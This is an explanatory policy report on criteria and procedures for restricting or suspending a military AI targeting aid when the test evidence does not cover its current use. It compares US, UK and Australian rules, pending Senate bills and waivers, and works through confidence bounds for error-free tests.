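# Suspending a military AI system when the evidence for it is insufficient: criteria and procedure

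## What it means to authorise, restrict and suspend a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to find objects in video, plan supply, steer drones and, in some weapons, select targets. Before a unit may use such a system on real missions, a defence authority must authorise it for stated purposes and under stated conditions. This formal permission is the system's operational authority. It is based on evidence, mostly test results together with legal and safety analysis, which can later prove insufficient for what the unit is doing with the system. Officials then have to decide whether to continue use as before, restrict it to narrower limits, or suspend it until someone has collected better evidence.

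Suppose a recognition aid flags military vehicles in drone video, and an analyst decides what to do about each flag. The authority that approved the aid required testing to show, with 95% confidence, that no more than 1% of its flags are wrong. Testers checked 299 flags in open terrain and 10 in towns, and found no errors. Analysts now use the aid in both settings, and nobody has seen it fail. But almost all the evidence of its accuracy comes from open terrain, and a wrong flag is presumably more likely to be on a civilian's truck in a town.

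### The permissions behind a system in service

"Authorised" sounds like a single yes. In practice a system in service depends on several permissions, which different offices grant on different evidence:

- Legal review of a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges member states to examine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful in some or all circumstances. Under the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), staff must take legal advice early on whether AI in a weapon needs this review, and at which stages of its life.
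- Safety approval. Safety officials judge whether the hazards to users and bystanders are tolerable.
- Cybersecurity authorisation, which American officials call an authority to operate. It lets a unit run the software on defence networks.
- Approval to field, which moves a system from tests and exercises into operational use.
- A commander's decision to employ the system on a given mission, under the rules of engagement in force there.

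The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) makes some of these permissions depend on others. Semi-autonomous weapons and certain defensive ones are exempt from its senior review. For the rest, three senior officials must approve fielding after verifying that lawyers have completed their review, that the system has working safety and cybersecurity measures, and that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions. Their approval depends on the other permissions but does not replace them. Commanders must then use the weapon in a manner consistent with its design, testing, certification and approval, so a properly fielded weapon can still be off limits for a particular task.

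In September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a memo to speed up the fielding of counter-drone equipment. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it treats the permissions separately, with different remedies for delays in operating authority, radio spectrum access, weapons safety review and legal review, and it does not change the rules on operational use. Obtaining authority to operate could by itself take months. The memo is meant to cut this to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

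Because the permissions are separate, losing one can stop a system's use while the others remain in force. Suppose a security team finds a flaw in the software that carries video to the recognition aid, and revokes its authority to operate. Analysts can no longer run the aid, although the findings on its accuracy, safety and legality have not changed. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a similar case on a much larger scale. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using all technology from the AI company Anthropic, and Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute was over contract terms, and no test had found that the models performed worse than before. Anthropic had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous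 weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The permissions a system needs depend on how officials classify it, and the recognition aid is hard to classify. The American directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. If the aid serves an unarmed surveillance drone and an analyst makes every decision, it probably falls outside the directive and does not need the senior review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a wider definition, under which software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike would count as a weapon system in its own right. The aid does less than that, but a flag it raises can be the first step towards a strike, and it is hard to say at which step software should count as a weapon.

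British officials have less need to settle the point because the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) expressly covers recognition software for surveillance. The Australian policy covers every AI technology its defence department uses. The American boundary may also move, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a yearly review after that. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had apparently published no new text by early December. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the review to particular weapons, so outsiders cannot learn much from past practice either.

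### Restriction, suspension and withdrawal

Defence rules have no common vocabulary for withdrawing permission to use an AI system. The UK Ministry of Defence refers to halting deployment and taking a system out of use, while the US Department of Defense refers to disengaging or deactivating it. These phrases conflate several decisions that have quite different effects.

Continued use leaves the operational authority unchanged, perhaps with closer monitoring. A restriction is an order that lets use continue within narrower limits of place, time, task, target type or degree of autonomy, such as an order to use the recognition aid only in open terrain. The British rules already require measures that bound a system's behaviour, and mention limits that are "geospatial, temporal, or functional". Limits on autonomy are likely to matter more as doctrine changes. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role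 For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes American targeting principles from April 2026 that foresee AI initiating actions while a human monitors. In current practice, the human initiates them, and a restriction could return a system to that arrangement. The order would have to describe the permitted functions, though, because people routinely confuse the labels for degrees of autonomy, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out.

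A suspension is a temporary order that stops all operational use of a system, or of a named version or function, until officials have obtained and reviewed the evidence stated in the order. The passing of a date is not enough to end it. Withdrawal permanently ends operational authority. If a suspension order does not state the evidence required, nobody knows what would end the suspension, and it can become a withdrawal that no one decided on.

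A suspended system can keep running as long as nobody acts on its output. The American directive defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments", and a suspension can use the same distinction. The recognition aid, for example, could go on processing live video while its flags stay hidden from anyone making a decision. Engineers call this shadow operation.

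Authorising, restricting or suspending a system is different from an operator switching it off during a mission. The American directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, and an operator who supervises an autonomous weapon must be able to end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would put methods for intervention and termination into law. These controls are for the individual operator. An analyst who distrusts the recognition aid one night can turn it off, and the next shift can turn it on again without breaking any rule, whereas a suspension binds the next shift and every other unit that has the aid. Switching the aid off also helps only when somebody notices a failure in time, and the aid's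 mistakes would look like its correct answers.

### Missing evidence and evidence of failure

Either adverse evidence or an evidence gap can lead an authority to reconsider a system. Adverse evidence shows that the system fails its standard or behaves outside its approved limits. An evidence gap is a lack of evidence that the system meets its standard in its present use. If an analyst found that the recognition aid had been flagging farm machinery as armoured vehicles often enough to break the 1% limit, that would be adverse evidence. The aid's use in towns is an example of an evidence gap, because all ten of its flags there were correct, but ten are too few to show that it meets its standard.

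Most rules about stopping use of a system apply when there is evidence of a problem. In Britain, officials who find an operational system behaving outside acceptable bounds must take it out of use until it has been reviewed at the appropriate level. The Pentagon's ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate systems that "demonstrate unintended behavior". The Senate draft that Liang describes would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Each of these measures depends on someone noticing that something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

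Rules about gaps in evidence also exist, but they tend to call for judgement or further testing and leave open whether use may continue in the meantime. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the level of confidence in a system to match how much people rely on it. Risk owners, the named officials who accept and answer for the risk of using a system, must judge throughout the system's life whether the evidence is adequate, but the rules do not specify what they must do if it is not. According to a cover note, organisations that cannot yet meet every requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. In the United States, the military departments must watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for additional testing. The Australian policy has officials document and accept a technology's limitations and provides for ongoing assurance, but it contains no rule on suspension.

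The American provision on modified weapons comes closest to a firm rule on gaps. If a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those that senior officials approved, the old approval no longer covers it and it needs a new review before fielding, even if the weapon has not failed. However, the provision's scope depends on how "substantially" is interpreted, and a waiver (a recorded decision to proceed without meeting a requirement) is available for urgent military need. The provision also does not cover the recognition aid if the aid is not a weapon.

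Gaps in the evidence arguably warrant a milder response than failures. A system that nobody has tested in towns may work well there, and if it is stopped, analysts would have to search the video by eye, and people miss vehicles too. In its definition of failure, the U.S. Department of Defense similarly says that minimising failure does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Hegseth goes further in his memo, telling approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk.

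For a system like the recognition aid, however, adverse evidence may never arrive. According to the British rules, mistakes by digital systems can be more subtle than those of robots because the output is typically not physical. When an analyst accepts a flag and passes it on, a wrong flag looks the same in the records as a correct one unless someone later establishes what the vehicle was, so months of use in towns without a reported error may add almost nothing to the ten flags that testers checked. A rule that allows suspension only after a failure suits equipment that fails visibly. An authority therefore cannot treat the absence of reported errors as equivalent to passing a test, though this does not prove that every gap in the evidence justifies a suspension.

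Gaps may also become more common. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. But Liang notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

### Why evidence about AI expires early

An AI system's operating domain is the terrain, weather, sensors, targets and enemy action for which its makers designed and tested it. British officials call this the operational design domain, and their rules state that no one can expect AI to be reliable outside it or guarantee that it will be free of errors inside it.

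In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code and check those lines. With machine learning, according to the UK Ministry of Defence, they often can't trace it to the most detailed level, because the system's behaviour comes from training data. The recognition aid has no section of code for towns that an engineer could inspect. Engineers must instead rely on a sample of test results, which is good evidence only about conditions like those it came from. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performance without failure under given conditions, and robustness as performance that holds up in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. By these definitions, the 299 flags provide evidence about the aid's reliability in open terrain but almost none about its robustness.

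An update can make sound test evidence out of date. A model retrained on new examples can lose earlier abilities (catastrophic forgetting), so the British rules require tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. Replacing the processor or the operating system can also be a substantive change, after which the project team must demonstrate satisfactory performance again. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, and officials need to know which version is running. An American instruction on AI-assisted software development, which took effect in September 2026, similarly requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

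A system's surroundings can change while its software stays the same. That may be all that happened to the recognition aid, if its unit moved from open country into towns. British rules require users to monitor whether a system is still inside its approved domain, which they define as the environment in which the AI has demonstrated acceptable performance. Whether towns belong to the aid's approved domain therefore depends on whether ten correct flags are statistically enough to demonstrate acceptable performance there.

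Enemies look for the conditions in which a system does badly. An opponent who learns that a recognition aid is in use can try decoys, new paint or different parking habits, and keep whatever works. Past accuracy may then overstate future accuracy, even in terrain that testers covered well. The American directive therefore requires tests against adversaries who adapt, and lists a change in expected countermeasures among the grounds for a new approval.

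ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo allows one safety review for each use of a system, and that the services may hold another only if a material change has created new risk. This limit is sensible for most equipment, because the people who modify equipment generally know they have done so. With AI, the material change may be a tactic the enemy adopted last week, and the office that would have to reopen the review may learn of it late.

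## Who can order a suspension, and who can overrule it

The analysts' unit knows that the recognition aid is now used in towns, and the test office knows that testers checked only 10 of its flags there. Suspending the aid for lack of evidence requires someone who knows both facts and whose order binds every unit that has it. The rules of the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia do not clearly provide such a person. They divide the relevant powers among several parties, from the analyst at the screen to the company that built the model. These parties differ in how fast they can act and what they stand to lose.

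### Operators and commanders

An analyst can turn the aid off in seconds and, seeing its flags one at a time, is well placed to notice if it starts to flag every bus. But analysts are poorly placed to notice an evidence gap, because they have no particular reason to know how many flags testers checked in each type of terrain. Training could tell them. The UK Ministry of Defence wants users to learn a system's limitations well enough to adjust their trust to the conditions. But even a well-informed analyst has a reason to leave the aid on, because the alternative is searching hours of video by eye.

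A commander knows where the unit is, what the aid's flags lead to and how badly the unit needs them, and can stop use of the aid throughout the command within an hour or so. But that need also gives the commander a conflict of interest, because a missed enemy vehicle endangers the commander's own soldiers, while a wrong flag in a town mostly endangers people outside the command.

The US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) gives nobody an express power to suspend a fielded system. A combatant commander, who runs American operations in a region or a field such as transport, could still cite the duty to use weapons consistently with their testing to stop a weapon's use in towns when nearly all the testing took place elsewhere. The order would apply only within that command. Another commander with the same weapon and the same thin evidence could interpret the duty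 differently and keep using the weapon.

Two bills that U.S. senators introduced in June 2026 would define the commander's part more closely. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require every high-consequence use of AI to have an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, with the "authority and practical ability to pause, override, deactivate, or terminate" it. AI that recommends targets for lethal operations counts as high-consequence, so the bill would probably cover the recognition aid, which the directive probably does not. A commander who has no other way to search the video may have the authority to stop the aid but little practical ability to do so, and the bill therefore makes fallback procedures a condition of approval. It also calls for procedures to pass uncertainty up the chain for review. However, the power to pause applies when law,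 policy or operational circumstances require it, so a commander would have to justify a pause for missing evidence on one of those grounds.

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act), a bill by U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, gives ultimate control over the use of force to a "designated commander", defined as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could mean a four-star general, who is unlikely to notice that one unit has moved from fields to streets.

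### Risk owners and programme managers

Paragraph 6 of the UK Ministry of Defence's directive makes the risk owner responsible for judging the evidence. Where there is considerable uncertainty, the risk owner must also understand it and explain the resulting risk to everyone involved in operating the system. The risk owner is therefore the natural person to suspend a system when the evidence is insufficient, but paragraph 6 requires them only to judge the evidence and explain the risk.

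Paragraph 91 sets out the duty to stop, which has different grounds. Officials must halt deployment when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. The paragraph's example is the duty to take a misbehaving system out of use pending review. Missing evidence is not among the grounds. Ten correct flags out of ten would give a risk owner only a weak basis for arguing that an untested targeting aid in a town is itself a catastrophic risk. Paragraph 76 offers a better argument for a halt, because it requires staff to demonstrate a system's performance to a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure, and the aid's record in towns plainly falls short of that. But the directive does not require a halt when paragraph 76 is breached.

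Paragraph 91 also leaves open who gives the order and which level is appropriate for the review. The approval levels for new projects suggest an answer to the second question. A use of AI with a critical or severe ethical risk goes to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. A major risk goes to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Moderate and minor risks stay within the organisation that holds the budget, and its leaders may delegate them further. If reviews after a halt follow the same levels, the risk rating determines who can return a system to use.

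The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. For the recognition aid, the main control is the analyst who checks each flag, and nobody knows how many wrong flags analysts catch in towns. Officials who assume that analysts catch nearly all of them will rate the risk as moderate and keep the decision at a low level, where probably nobody will examine that assumption.

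Each budget-holding organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer must ensure that all the organisation's AI projects have proper assurance, and must understand and accept the risk when a product passes from its developers to its users. The officer sees more systems than any single risk owner, and so is more likely to notice when several of them share a gap. But the published directive does not expressly give the officer power to suspend a system, and it leaves the details of the role to a second part.

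For activities that put lives at risk, British defence organisations also have duty holders, named senior people who are personally accountable for keeping the danger tolerable. A duty holder who cannot show that the danger is tolerable should stop the activity or refer the decision to someone more senior. This is arguably closer to a rule on missing evidence than anything in paragraph 91, because the burden of proof is on the duty holder.

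Risk owners and duty holders have mixed motives. Many accepted the risk themselves, so suspending the system means admitting that they did so on too little evidence. But their personal responsibility also gives them a reason to suspend it, at least for those who expect to still be in post when something goes wrong.

A programme manager, who oversees buying and maintaining a system, has the test reports and usually knows which version each unit runs. Within days, the manager can hold back an update or notify every unit of the system's limits. The manager is as well placed as any official to know about the ten flags, but has more reason than most to keep quiet about them, since the programme's budget and the manager's reputation depend on the system staying in use.

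Programme managers don't always know what happens to a system after delivery, either. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, of 10 officials involved in building 10 AI weapons and tools. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The department has more than 300 such projects, and some of the ten were at an early stage, so the answers are weak evidence about the whole department. Still, a manager whose system isn't monitored would probably learn of the unit's move into towns only by accident, if at all.

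### Certifying bodies

Testers, safety regulators, lawyers and cybersecurity officials each certify one aspect of a system. They know the evidence on that aspect better than anyone else in government, and most of them gain nothing from the system's use. But they can be too ready to suspend it, because they answer for accidents and not for the vehicles that analysts miss without the aid. Those who originally certified the system may instead be reluctant to suspend it.

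The officials who can suspend a system have very uneven powers. American cybersecurity officials have the strongest, because they can revoke a system's authority to operate even if nobody has detected an attack. The Pentagon therefore already accepts, in cybersecurity, that a unit may not run a system until someone has shown that the risk is acceptable.

Nothing equivalent exists for accuracy. Under the Department of Defense directive, the operational test office approves test plans for major programmes, evaluates whether weapons have met the required standard, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer monitors AI in weapons and advises the defence secretary. The directive gives neither an express power to stop use. A tester who finds that the aid has barely been tested in towns can only report it, even though an official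 who finds an unpatched flaw in its software may be able to shut it down the same day.

Britain's Defence Safety Authority, the ministry's internal regulator, is independent of the programmes it inspects and can use its enforcement powers to prohibit an unsafe activity. It deals with safety, chiefly accidents that injure personnel or the public. If the aid wrongly flagged a civilian's truck and this led to a strike, officials would probably treat it as a matter of targeting and the law of armed conflict, so the authority may not be able to act on the aid's record in towns.

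Certifying bodies also need staff. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division helps teach programme teams the department's guidelines. KJZZ reports that the auditors found the division had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others.

### Senior officials and ministers

A defence secretary or minister can stop a system everywhere at once with an ordinary order, even if the AI policy has no clause on suspension. Without such a clause, however, nobody is required to give the order. People at this level rarely know details such as how many flags were checked in towns. They rely on briefings, which can take weeks to reach them and often come from the programme's own staff. Many have also publicly committed to adopting AI quickly.

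Any one of the three officials who conduct the senior review of autonomous weapons can block fielding. The directive does not specify whether one of them can also withdraw approval alone once a weapon is in service, so an official who changes their mind may need the other two to agree.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25, the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security, and rescinded the guidance that went with it. The new memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but it does not assign anyone the duty to stop a system whose evidence falls short. It left such details largely to later documents, including the revised weapons directive, which is apparently still unpublished, and a policy for governing AI in national security systems, both due within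 90 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to publish that policy, and a classified annex covers sensitive issues, so outsiders may never learn what instructions either contains about stopping use.

The drafters of the policy for national security systems must keep it consistent, "to the extent appropriate", with the rules for other government systems. The memorandum cites the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) as an example of those rules. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for high-impact uses of AI, including testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. An agency must discontinue a high-impact use that does not comply, even if nobody has shown that the AI has failed or harmed anyone. If the policy included this duty, the recognition aid's use in towns would probably have to end until someone tested it there or granted a waiver. But M-25-21 does not itself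 apply to national security systems, and the drafters could leave the duty out if they judged it inappropriate.

Australia's defence policy on AI names Accountable Officers but gives them no express power to suspend a system. Presumably they would rely on their ordinary authority as commanders or managers, which is enough to order a suspension but does not require them to order one.

### Waivers

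An official who wants to keep using a system despite a missing requirement can seek a waiver. The US deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon if there is an urgent military need. Four officials can request this waiver, and three of them would otherwise have to verify the evidence before the weapon is fielded. The Department of Defense directive sets no time limit on the waiver and no conditions on using the weapon under it.

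The waiver removes only the requirement for senior review. The directive's separate requirements for realistic testing and legal review stay in force, and no official can waive the law of armed conflict. Section 1061 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to report these waivers to Congress. Reporting doesn't block a waiver, but it makes it harder for the department to use waivers routinely and quietly.

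Other rules also allow exceptions. Under M-25-21, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice by a written determination. The British equivalent is tailoring. When a project cannot comply with a requirement, its staff must assess and manage the additional risk.

The tightest limits apply to waivers for keeping certain suppliers. The White House memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. An agency can keep such a company only under a waiver that lasts at most a year, and the agency's head must personally report the waiver to two presidential advisers within 30 days. By contrast, a waiver for a weapon that skipped its senior review can in principle last as long as the weapon does.

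A waiver leaves a record. If a commander suspends a system, however, a superior in the same chain can usually overrule the suspension with an order, and none of these texts requires written reasons for it. It would be reasonable to treat any order that lifts a suspension before the missing evidence is supplied as a waiver that needs a signature, a reason and an end date.

### Legislatures

Legislators know the least about any one system and take the longest to act. A member may also protect a programme that employs constituents, or attack one to embarrass the government. But legislators, unlike officials further down, can change what happens when nobody makes a decision.

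The clearest example is Schiff's bill, which would require the defence secretary to review every covered weapon in use when the act takes effect and tell Congress whether each one complies with the bill's rules on design, testing and prohibited uses. If the secretary "cannot attest" that a system complies, the secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of it. A secretary without test results would have no basis for attesting to compliance, so missing evidence would be a ground for suspension even without proof of a failure.

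But the same paragraph weakens the rule by requiring a remediation plan for each such system, with a justification, if any, "for continued use of the system pending remediation". If all use has ceased, there is no continued use to justify. The justification could perhaps serve as a request for an exception, but the U.S. Senate bill names nobody who could grant one. Another section requires reports every six months on fielded systems whose compliance the department cannot certify, again with any justification for keeping them in the field. Under the bill as introduced, a government lawyer would therefore have a fair argument for continuing to use such a system.

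The review would also happen only once, covering weapons in use when the act takes effect, 180 days after enactment. The secretary would have another 180 days to finish it. A system that moved into new terrain a year later would fall under the six-monthly reports, which contain no order to stop. The bill exempts systems that only identify potential targets, such as the recognition aid, from most of its requirements, but apparently not from those on testing, which call for realistic environments with civilians present. If the aid counted as part of a weapon system, the secretary would have to attest to such testing, and ten flags in towns could hardly meet that requirement.

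Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill would let the military use semi-autonomous weapons, and certain defensive autonomous ones, only if the defence secretary certified that they had been tested under conditions that reflect the intended environment. Any other autonomous weapon would need a joint resolution of Congress that names the system and its missions. The approval would expire after three years, and to renew it the secretary would have to certify that the system had stayed within its approved limits.

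At present, a system stays in use unless someone acts to stop it. With an expiry date, its use would end unless the officials who want to keep it made a case for doing so. But a three-year term is long for software that may change every month, and a certificate that a system stayed within its limits adds no evidence of its accuracy within them.

Both bills went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Any of these ideas is more likely to become law through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2027 was apparently still unsettled in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes a memo of 3 December in which the Pentagon still planned to work with Congress that month on legislation for a new Autonomous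 Warfare Command.

### Suppliers and the Anthropic designation

The company that trained a model may know, from its own tests or from other customers, of weaknesses that no official has heard about. If it also hosts the model, it can stop every unit's access within minutes. But it has a commercial reason to keep quiet about a weakness, and it may have its own reasons for withdrawing a product during an operation.

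The White House memorandum is meant to remove that power. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a system the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A military's insistence on this is understandable, but it means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault can only warn the government and wait, and may need approval even to repair it.

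Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill could make the warning compulsory for makers of designated frontier models. They would have 72 hours to report incidents such as theft of a model or tampering with its training data, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour. The department would then have seven days to notify Congress. Most of the reporting requirements concern security and dangerous capabilities. Poor performance in towns would be reportable only under a catch-all clause on behaviour that poses a significant risk to military operations, and a supplier might well decide that the clause does not apply.

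Distrust of suppliers was also central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Lawsuits over the company's designation as a supply-chain risk have produced conflicting rulings under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, 2026). According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November.

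A military cannot plan around a tool that its maker may alter or withhold. But a supplier has a legitimate interest in refusing uses that it thinks are wrong or unsafe, and a government that punishes such refusals will probably hear fewer warnings from other suppliers. Neither ruling, on the reported grounds, depended on how well the company's models worked.

This makes a designation a poor substitute for a suspension. It applies to a company, so it can remove products that work well along with those that don't, and passing a test would not reverse it. It could also cast doubt on real suspensions, because a supplier in dispute with the government may suspect retaliation when officials stop its system for lack of evidence. Officials can defend a suspension more easily if they state in the order what evidence is missing.

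Contract terms may soon provide another way to remove systems for reasons other than performance. In October the Pentagon issued templates for enforcing the administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when it buys language models. According to The Vanguard USA, the civilian memorandum they are based on calls for contracts under which a vendor's refusal to correct a breach can support termination. The memorandum is not binding for national security systems, but it encourages agencies to apply the same terms to those systems where practicable.

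### Letting many people stop a system and few restart it

On a military firing range, anyone who sees a danger may call a ceasefire, but only the officer in charge may let firing resume. The same arrangement has clear advantages for military AI. A needless strike cannot be undone, so it is worth risking a needless suspension, which usually slows work for only some hours. Different people know different things about a system, and if only one office could suspend it, that office would not act on problems it didn't know about. It also makes sense to limit who can restart the system, because that decision requires someone to review all the evidence together, which a large group does badly.

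Giving more people the power to suspend a system is likely to cause more needless stops. Suppose that in a given month each person with this power has a 30% chance of noticing a real fault and a 2% chance of stopping a system that is working properly, and that they act independently. With five such people, the chance that at least one catches a real fault is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and the chance of a needless stop is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. With 20 people, the chances are over 99% and about 33%, so the extra 15 people add about 17 percentage points of detection and 24 of false alarms. In practice the gain in detection is likely to be smaller, since people who watch the same screens tend to miss the same mistakes.

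False alarms do more harm in war than on a range. If a few flagged oddities were enough to shut down the recognition aid across a whole theatre, an enemy could cause them with painted plywood decoys. Units that lose a useful tool too often may also work around the rules, for instance by not reporting the oddities they see.

Who should be able to order a suspension depends largely on how far each person's order reaches. An analyst could stop the system at one workstation, and a commander could stop it throughout one command. Either would have to report the pause at once to an official who has the test records and can turn it into a general suspension. A false alarm would then do little harm, and an enemy who used plywood decoys to provoke one would gain little.

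Evidence gaps need a different arrangement, because analysts cannot see them on the screen. Twenty analysts are no more likely than five to notice that testers checked only ten flags in towns. It helps to give the power to suspend to people whose job is to compare where a system is in use with where testers have tried it. The test office is the best candidate, provided that units have to tell it where they use the aid. Its order could bind every unit until the risk owner, or someone more senior, either accepts new evidence or signs a waiver. The programme manager should not be able to lift the order.

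If only a few officials can restart a system, a sound one may stand idle because they are busy. A deadline for the decision would help, as long as a missed deadline sends the case to a higher official and does not end the suspension automatically. Signature requirements also affect decisions. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth's counter-drone memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If officials must sign to refuse a restart but not to approve one, a tired official will tend to approve it.

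## Judging whether the evidence is sufficient

Before an official can decide whether to suspend the recognition aid, somebody has to work out what the evidence for it shows. The order of the questions matters, because a strong test of the wrong claim, or of an old version, is worth little:

1. What claim did the authority accept when it authorised the system?
2. Which evidence supports that claim?
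3. Does the evidence come from the version now in use and from the conditions in which units now use it?
4. How strong is the evidence?
5. Who checked it, apart from the people who built or bought the system?

### The claim and the evidence for it

The authority approved the aid on the claim that, with 95% confidence, no more than 1% of its flags are wrong. This claim doesn't limit how many military vehicles the aid misses, so an aid that flagged only the most obvious tanks could meet it. It also doesn't specify whether the 1% limit applies in each type of terrain or only on average. If it is an average, the aid could often be wrong in towns and still comply, as long as most of its flags came from open country. An official who cannot tell which the authority intended should assume that the limit applies in each type of terrain where analysts use the aid, because accuracy elsewhere does not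 protect people in a town.

Paragraph 76 of the UK Ministry of Defence's directive ties the required confidence to the risk of failure but gives no scale of dependability. Each project team therefore has to decide whether a flag that can lead to a strike requires 95% or 99% confidence. Civilian rules give little guidance on this number. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) examines 37 British and EU documents on assurance and finds that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies.

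Where AI supplements or replaces an existing method, the British directive also has staff consider that method's performance targets, and suggests that showing at least equivalent performance overall may be enough. For the recognition aid, the existing method is an analyst searching the video by eye. This can serve as a benchmark only if someone has measured how often unaided analysts mistake a civilian truck for a military one.

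The evidence for a claim usually comes in several kinds, which people tend to confuse. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which concerns the use of AI in safety-critical engineering, distinguishes mathematical proof, empirical data, recorded decisions by someone with authority, and engineering assumptions that have some support but no proof. Only a proof fully establishes that a condition is met, and the aid has none. Its 309 checked flags are empirical data, and the belief that the camera used in testing resembles the one now in service is an engineering assumption. The authority's approval is a recorded decision, which shows that someone with the power to accept the evidence did so but adds nothing to the evidence. A unit that has used an approved system for a year may well come to treat the approval as proof that the system works.

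### The present version and the present conditions

To find out which test results still apply, an official needs records that link each result to a software version and a setting. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such records for a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Ideally, each time the monitor makes a decision, the log stores the software version, the sensor input and tags for the driving conditions. An assessor then counts only the decisions made by one software version under one set of conditions, such as dry urban roads by day within a narrow range of speeds. For the recognition aid, the relevant results are those from towns with the present software and camera. They include ten flags at most, and fewer if testers collected some of those flags with an earlier version.

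The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the test environment and the operational one. Some are easy to overlook, such as a change in the ratio of civilian to military vehicles, which can raise the share of wrong flags even if the aid recognises each vehicle equally well. Suppose the aid flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 0.1% of civilian ones everywhere. On open ground with equal numbers of both, about one flag in 950 is wrong. In a town with 1,000 civilian vehicles and ten military ones, the aid produces on average one wrong flag and 9.5 correct ones. About 9.5% of flags are then wrong, nearly ten times the limit.

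A test set can hide this effect. The British directive notes that rare classes may have to be over-represented in the data so that a model learns to classify them properly. That is sensible for training, but if testers also checked the aid on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles, they would learn little about the share of its flags that would be wrong in a town.

### What a test without errors shows

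Suppose the aid's true error rate is p, and each flag is independent of the others. The chance that one flag is correct is 1 − p, and the chance that n flags in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

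(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 299 clean flags, the bound is 0.997%, just under the aid's 1% limit. With 298 it would have been just over, which is presumably why the testers checked 299. For the ten clean flags in towns, the bound is about 26%.

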